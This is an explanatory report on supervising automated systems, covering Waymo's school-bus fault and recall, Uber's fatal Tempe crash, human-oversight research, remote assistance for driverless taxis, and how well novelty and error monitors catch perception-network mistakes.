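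According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Driverless cars mostly fall outside both articles because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate approval rules.

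### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers driving without a human behind the wheel up to January 2025. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage in the cities where Waymo operates.

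Waymo's cars differed most from the benchmark in collisions between vehicles at junctions. They had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Across all types of crash, they had 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, but this figure is much less precise because it comes from only a handful of crashes. Kusano and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

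Everyone who wrote the study worked for Waymo, which is a reason to check their choice of benchmark, especially how they adjusted for where the cars drive and for injuries that people don't report to the police. Waymo has less control over the crash counts, because it must report crashes to NHTSA, which publishes them.

In later figures quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is fairly strong, though how many miles are needed to prove a rate is a separate question.

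### Who noticed the school buses

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case of the school-bus fault on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The company only later recognised the incident as a case of the fault.

WXIA-TV in Atlanta brought the problem to the public that month when it aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) also dates that incident to 22 September. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. The two descriptions differ enough that they may refer to separate events.

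NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on that one media report, with no reports from the manufacturer. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to review its bus-camera footage. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's drivers had reported nothing, but the video showed a series of violations going back to the first week of classes in August. The cameras were there to catch human drivers. Software flags a possible violation, staff at the camera company BusPatrol review it, and the district's police decide whether to send the owner a citation.

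Waymo, a television station and a school district each held part of the record. Waymo had detailed data on its own cars. The district had no access to those data, but it could count violations without relying on Waymo's software to recognise a bus.

### The fix and the recall

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out the corrected priority rule without waiting for the next regular software release. The rollout finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

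Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November, the day the rollout began, to say that software updates were in place. By 20 November the district had found five violations that occurred after the letter, bringing its total to 19. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

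In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD demanded that the company stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Pickford said that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to stop.

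Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the recall did not change the cars. But it put Waymo's explanation on the public record, where other people could check it against their own.

Waymo's explanation doesn't account for every case. The company blamed its August software release, which it told NHTSA had reached most of the fleet in mid-September. But Atlanta's schools counted six cases starting in May, and Austin's started in August. Unless those dates are wrong, some cars were passing school buses before the fault existed or before most of the fleet had it. Waymo's engineers found the fault because of an increase in such events, which also suggests that some had happened earlier.

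### The violations that came afterwards

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The company later said it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), and the district's total reached 24. Atlanta's count rose from six to nine by late January.

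Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. The district had been recording 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, and recorded five in the next eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week. But schools close for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays in that period, and numbers this small can change a lot by chance alone.

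The violation of 12 January also had a different cause from the one given in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes the violation in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

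In this case the software acted correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. The November correction could not have prevented that, because it dealt with how cars weigh a stopped bus against the risk of blocking it. A service record can show that the same bad outcome keeps happening, but not, on its own, whether it has one cause or several. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for not only a list of incidents but also the cars' planned paths, their predictions of what other road users would do, video of any remote assistance, and an explanation of each decision.

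On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are involved and quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March 2026.

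Neither side's statement settles whether the fix worked. The period after the fix was several times longer than the period between the faulty release and the fix, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become rarer. Waymo's claim is about citations, which depend on cameras and police, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. With that number for each month, the agency could calculate the rate of incidents per encounter before and after the fix. But it has marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

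### How a good average can hide a repeated fault

When journalists asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its crash record. It told CBS News that its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, which is another way of stating the 92% reduction (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault over about seven weeks, during which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. None of those events was a collision, so they didn't add to the crash count. The peer-reviewed study couldn't have included them anyway, because its data end seven months before the faulty release.

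An injury would barely have changed the average either. Suppose human drivers would injure 50 pedestrians over a certain distance and Waymo's cars injure 4, which is 92% fewer. If one of the cars then injures a child getting off a bus, the total rises to 5, which is still 90% fewer.

A comparison with human drivers on this particular offence, like the one Waymo's Safety Board considered, would be more relevant. The Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations, of which Waymo's 24 were about 0.3%. Whether that is high or low depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus belonged to Waymo.

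Pickford himself called the 24 a small drop in the bucket, but he added that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, whose fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does, but it identifies an important difference. A ticket teaches one person a lesson. A repeated fault in a fleet is more dangerous than one bad driver, because all the cars running the same software will keep making the mistake until engineers correct it, but it is also easier to remove, because a successful correction reaches all of them within days.

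Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, rejects Waymo's use of its average altogether. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he reads the company's statement as saying that because its cars are safe overall, people should overlook its choice to keep putting schoolchildren in avoidable danger.

The best argument on Waymo's side is that a pause could also lead to injuries. If its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road for eight hours a day would move some passengers into human-driven cars and might cause more injuries than it prevented. That depends on how many of those trips would take place anyway and how dangerous the school-bus violations are, and neither figure is public. Waymo also had options short of a full pause, such as keeping its cars away from streets with school-bus stops at certain hours.

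It has accepted such limits for other faults. According to NHTSA, it adopted weather restrictions as an interim remedy after the flood, and restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. A crash average helps to decide whether a fleet should be on the road at all, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the fleet should keep driving past school buses while engineers look for the cause.

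### The test of adequacy

The fourth view requires the people responsible for a system to find harmful or unlawful behaviour in service before it injures someone, and to correct it before it becomes a pattern. They must count violations and near misses as well as crashes, and divide each count by the number of situations in which the event could have happened. They must check their counts against records they don't control, such as footage from bus cameras. They should also say in advance what rate would make them restrict the service. After a correction, they must show that the bad outcome has become rarer, whatever its causes, and keep restrictions in place until they can.

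## Fifth view: keep a person able to understand and intervene

A service record can reveal a fault only after it has appeared on the road. By the time Austin's school district asked Waymo for a pause, the violations had been going on for months, and the district had no power to stop the cars itself. Supporters of the fifth view want someone to be able to foresee a serious mistake and prevent it.

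Supporters of this view give both practical and moral reasons. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report the hope that people are better than AI systems at applying social norms and judging unusual cases. A run-time monitor enforces only the limits that engineers thought to write down, while a person might notice a danger that nobody had listed. On moral grounds, supporters think that if a machine makes a decision that could kill someone, a person should have been able to decide otherwise and should answer for the result.

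### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody is responsible because nobody made the decision. Requiring a person to press a button doesn't necessarily close the gap, because someone who presses it whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the target is, has very little control.

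Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from "guidance control", an idea in the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people have guidance control over an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. They derive two conditions that an autonomous system has to meet:

- **Tracking:** the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
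- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to appreciate both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

Waymo's school-bus fault looks like a failure of tracking. The engineers had a good reason to keep cars from blocking buses and a much stronger reason to protect children, but the cars' behavior reflected the weaker one. Tracing is harder to judge. Engineers could identify the priority rule afterwards, and a company committee had the authority to change it, but apparently nobody understood before the release how the new prediction method would interact with that rule.

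Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs, so a taxi with no operator could meet both even if one with a bored safety driver failed both. This makes the account more useful for judging how a company designs its cars than for deciding whether a particular person could have stopped a particular car.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act has more specific rules. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

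- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

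For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties also applies to Article 14.

The second item on the list is weaker than it may look, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases a reviewer must clear an hour. Another article of the Act does require that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

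### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues ask what would make oversight reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only with all four of the following:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
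- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, the first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. So if an overseer had no working brake or no way of knowing about the danger, the company can't count that person as a safeguard, and it will be hard to justify blaming them.

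Meeting one condition also can't make up for missing another. An overseer with a perfect view of the road still can't stop the car without a brake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles when so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The overseer then lacks self-control in their sense, and hiring someone more conscientious may not help.

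### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Bainbridge pointed out that people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also lose skills that they rarely use. When they have to take over, something has already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. Making the automation more reliable worsens both the lapses in attention and the loss of skill.

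Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 40 metres in 2 seconds and over 500 metres in 26. Drivers generally respond faster in an emergency, but they can have both hands on the wheel without understanding what is happening. Designers also have to plan for the slowest drivers, not just the average one.

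People who are paying attention can still defer to a machine that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

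More recent work suggests that training doesn't solve this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those given unaltered advice. Both experiments involved medical advice, so the figures don't carry over to driving, but remote assistants also have to make quick judgements about what a machine shows them.

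People also make the opposite mistake. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who trust a system too little, or are overconfident in themselves, override accurate outputs.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks the evidence counts against the legal requirement itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents and argued that people cannot provide the oversight many of them require. An oversight rule can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who approves its decisions. Green would require an agency, before adopting a system, to show that the system is appropriate and that people can oversee it, and then to put the plan through democratic review.

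### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 mph. The operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and the automated system, keeping her hands and foot close to the controls, and intervening in an emergency.

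NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside its path | Looking down |
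| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in its path, can no longer steer around her, and begins a one-second wait without sounding an alarm | Looking down |
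| 1 | Still waiting | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

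Uber had added the one-second wait because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system checked the hazard while the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The design therefore relied on the operator most when the alarm would come too late for her to use. She had 0.2 seconds to respond to this alarm, whereas about 19 minutes earlier she had taken 3 seconds to take control after the system warned her that it was switching off.

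The operator could have learned of the danger sooner only by looking at the road. The system had been reclassifying Herzberg for about four seconds but gave the operator no warning, and the tablet beside her showed the car's route and movement. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much further than the car's video suggests, which shows Herzberg for only about the last 2 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

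A rough calculation supports this. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away, travelling at 20 m/s. If the operator had recognised the danger then, taken 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 7 m/s², she would have needed 59 metres to stop (30 while reacting and 29 while braking).

According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data show no interaction in the 19 minutes since she had re-engaged the system. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and that kind of experience teaches people not to watch.

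The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency, or trusting a machine so much that one stops checking it. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had video of its operators but rarely reviewed it. It had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise used two.

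The crash also gives supporters of the first view an argument. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With the emergency braking on and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a fairly simple automatic brake would have been a better safeguard than the operator.

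### Making the job possible

Supporters of the fifth view can reply that Uber gave its operator a job that few people could do well for long. After the crash, the company put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. The NTSB said the changes to staffing and monitoring began to address the deficiencies.

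Earlier alarms would help too. Uber's system could have alerted the operator when it kept reclassifying an object near its path, which might have given her 3 or 4 seconds. But it might also have sounded alarms for many harmless objects, and operators who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them.

Another approach is to give people fewer and better-chosen decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method based on conformal prediction, which uses calibration data much as the anomaly detectors of the second view do. The machine produces a set of possible answers, and the probability that the set contains the right one is at or above a chosen level. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, restricting the person's choice to this set made the combined decisions more accurate. The method also gives the person a reason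 to pay attention, since they see only cases the machine couldn't narrow to one answer.

Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that training and confidence scores have had inconsistent results. They also point to cases where operators caught automated systems' errors, so the evidence doesn't show that oversight never works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, suggests making the work motivating and satisfying so overseers are more likely to care about doing it well. A second overseer can help, though two people who see the same misleading screen may make the same mistake.

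None of this is enough if the overseer lacks the authority to halt the system. An employee who expects trouble for stopping a service unnecessarily will tend to wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

### Remote assistance in 2026

The people who can help a driverless taxi usually work in an office. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about this work. His office published their letters along with its own findings, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

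Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026 describes about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Around half of the agents work in the Philippines. They answer questions sent by the cars, such as how to get around an obstacle, but don't watch the cars. An available agent usually answers within seconds and then waits for the next request from any car. The car stays in control throughout and can reject the answer. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent replies.

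Waymo's agents can't drive the cars. A specially trained team in the US has a tool that could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and reboot its systems when the car sends a request for help. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, at up to 10 mph, so that a car stuck in a bad position doesn't have to wait for someone to reach it. The letter is inconsistent about when they can take control. One passage gives a limit of 2 mph, and another requires the car to be stationary.

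Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its remote staff can only give advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck has to stay safe without help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Markey's office was concerned about the communication delay between cars and agents. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 for information travelling from Motional's cars to its agents. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those overseas. The office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it knew of no equivalent threshold for remote advice.

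Signal delay matters most when someone is driving the car remotely. At 10 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could matter next to a pedestrian. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive remotely at that speed, and it gave no figure for its delay. Delay matters less when a stopped Waymo car sends a question to an agent, because the agent takes longer to look at the scene and answer than the signal takes to cross the Pacific.

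All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help. Waymo said the raw number of requests was "not material" because its cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility said companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. Tesla did not address the question in its published answers.

May Mobility has a point, since companies could lower their figures by redefining a request, as they could with disengagements. But without the figures, nobody outside the companies can judge whether they have enough agents. Suppose each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds. Waymo's 70 agents could then handle 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars could request help about once every 21 minutes. That may be enough on an ordinary day. But if every car requested help at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes. Something similar happened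 on a smaller scale during the San Francisco power cut.

Each company also assured the senator that its cars would ignore unsafe advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus after a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. The office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, which Waymo doesn't require of its overseas staff. A missing licence seems unlikely to explain the error, because the agent was in Michigan.

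Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He also announced that he would introduce legislation covering where remote agents work, their qualifications, connection delays and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Waymo's arrangement avoids the problem that Bainbridge described, because nobody has to monitor a car that rarely goes wrong. That is probably a better use of 70 people than asking each of them to watch 43 cars. But the agents can help only with problems that a car detects. If a car confidently misreads a scene, it won't request help, and no agent will be watching. This kind of remote assistance is useful support for a system that is already safe without it, but it doesn't give a person the chance to intervene that the fifth view requires.

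### The test of adequacy

On the fifth view, supervision is adequate if, for every decision with serious consequences, the people responsible can identify someone who can notice that the system is going wrong, understand enough to choose a better action, and carry it out in time. They must show this by measuring how real overseers perform during ordinary shifts, including how often they miss rare faults and how often they accept wrong advice. They must also show that overseers have the authority to halt the system and that there are enough overseers when many systems need help at once. If no person could respond in time, the designers must provide an automatic safeguard instead of relying on a person to intervene.

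## Does unfamiliar input predict failure?

Waymo's remote agents can help a car only if it detects that it is in difficulty. Supporters of the second view would raise an alarm whenever the input is unlike the training data, because they expect learned components to fail on such input. Even if they are right, the alarm can still predict errors poorly.

Suppose a taxi's camera takes 10,000 images, of which 500 are unfamiliar. The perception network misreads 100 of the unfamiliar images and 95 of the 9,500 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and nothing else, would give this result:

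| | Misread | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, so flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Familiar, so not flagged | 95 | 9,405 |

Unfamiliarity predicts failure here. The network misreads 20% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones. But the detector catches only 100 of the 195 errors, and four out of five of its alarms reject a correct reading. A better novelty detector wouldn't help, because this one already classifies every image correctly as familiar or unfamiliar.

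The same detector could look excellent or useless if the error rates or the share of unfamiliar images were different. So researchers have to measure how much unfamiliar inputs and errors overlap for each network and setting.

### A perfect detector that misses errors

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made an early and clear case that a model can handle unfamiliar input correctly and still fail on familiar input. They argued that a monitor's job is to reject wrong outputs, and that researchers had adopted novelty detection as a proxy for this.

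The researchers used three standard collections of small images and two pretrained networks of different designs for each. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed kinds of object the network had no label for, three were ordinary test images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to fool a network. This gave 54 combinations. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector.

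The perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the 18 combinations with new kinds of object. It missed a larger share on the altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct readings.

The 7% figure probably makes novelty detection look better than it is, because it depends on how many novel images are in the test. Suppose a network misreads 5% of familiar images and every novel one. If half the images are novel, a perfect novelty detector misses about 5% of the errors. If one in 20 is novel, which is closer to what a taxi might encounter, the detector misses about 49%.

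Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking changed when they scored them on errors instead of novelty. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of a network's internal features on its training images and rejects anything outside that range, caught the largest share of errors. Its novelty scores did not predict this, so an engineer choosing a monitor from a novelty benchmark could easily have overlooked it.

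Errors can occur even on familiar input: one of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on. When the researchers removed misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs and accept right ones, regardless of whether the input is familiar.

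### Three monitors on runway images

The 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues compares monitors more directly, because it scored three kinds on the same task with the same measures. They trained a network to find the runway in images of an aircraft's approach, using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20% of the test images, by missing the runway, placing it inaccurately or finding one that wasn't there.

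The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the planned approach. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme relative to the training set. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor worked like Outside-the-Box, using the network's internal features for each detected runway.

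The published safety gains and availability costs can be converted into the share of images that each monitor rejected and the share of errors that it caught:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 21% | 23% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% |
| OMS | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch roughly the same percentage of errors as the percentage of images it rejected. The OOD monitor did barely better than random. The OMS monitor caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor while rejecting little more than half as many images.

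Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since independent random monitors would also catch mostly different errors. The three monitors together beat chance, but only by 48% to 41%.

This was a limited test of novelty detection, because the OOD monitor was deliberately simple and most of the test images weren't very strange. A second experiment corrupted the images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three severities. The OOD monitor caught every error in six of the 15 conditions, but in five of those six it rejected every image, including those the network had read correctly.

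The monitor's rejection rate was also a poor guide to how much a corruption harmed the network's accuracy. The thickest fog raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%, yet the monitor rejected 95% of the images. Under medium frosted blur, the error rate was 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images and caught 16% of the errors, slightly fewer than it would have caught by rejecting the same number of images at random.

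The OMS monitor had the opposite weakness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, but the monitor rejected only 13% of all images and caught 6% of the errors. One likely reason is that the monitor examines only the runways the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when the network misses the runway.

On this evidence, monitors that detect symptoms of error are more useful for inputs close to the training data, while monitors that detect novelty are more useful for inputs far from it. Dario and colleagues recommend running the novelty monitor first to remove the clearly abnormal images, then running the OMS monitor on the rest. They acknowledge that all these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

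### What common detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors do not measure novelty. Some use a network's uncertainty as a proxy for it, and others use the distance between internal features.

A network may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a bus even though its training set was full of buses. It may also be confident about a tram, even if it was never trained on one, because it can learn to tell buses from trucks without registering the features that make a tram different. Li and colleagues find that these mistakes cause errors in detecting unfamiliar inputs that cannot be removed by larger models, more data, better estimates of uncertainty or training on examples of unfamiliar images. They add that generative models, which try to learn the distribution of the inputs directly, have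 fundamental limitations of their own.

This criticism is more serious for novelty detection than for error detection. The blurred bus is not novel, but an alarm about it may well identify an error by the network. This may partly explain why detectors rank differently on the two tasks.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor with a third aim, to check whether the network's internal representation contains the features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. For example, suppose a network normally locates a runway from its edges and markings. If it reports a position while those features are inactive, the monitor would reject the position even if it were correct.

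The paper also uses the term "out-of-model-scope", but with a different meaning. Guérin and colleagues treat every correct output as within the model's scope, whereas here a correct output without the proper basis is outside it.

### Why no detector can cover every kind of novelty

A better detector might overcome some of these problems, but there is a limit to what any detector can learn from familiar data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study that limit using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In outline, a problem is learnable in this sense if some method satisfies

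R(D, hₙ) − R(D, h*) ≤ ε(n) for every D, with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

Here D is a combination of familiar and unfamiliar data the system might encounter, hₙ is the rule the method learns from n familiar examples, h* is the best available rule for D, and R is the error rate. The inequality must hold on average or with high probability over the choice of training examples. With enough data, the method must come close to the best rule in every case.

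A simple example shows why this can be impossible. Suppose 80% of familiar images look ordinary and 20% look odd, and half the images in operation are unfamiliar. In city A every unfamiliar object looks odd, and in city B every unfamiliar object looks ordinary. The possible rules have these error rates, counting a rejected familiar image and an accepted unfamiliar one equally:

| Rule | City A | City B |
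|---|---|---|
| Reject odd-looking images | 10% | 60% |
| Reject ordinary-looking images | 90% | 40% |
| Reject everything, or nothing | 50% | 50% |

The best rule for city A is a bad one for city B, and vice versa. But the training data contain only familiar images, so they are the same for both cities. A million more familiar images would not show which city the taxi is going to.

Fang and colleagues find a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios. They note that some assumptions behind these results may not hold in practice, and they work out exactly when learning is possible in some practical settings. In the example, an engineer who knows that unfamiliar objects will look odd can reject odd-looking images.

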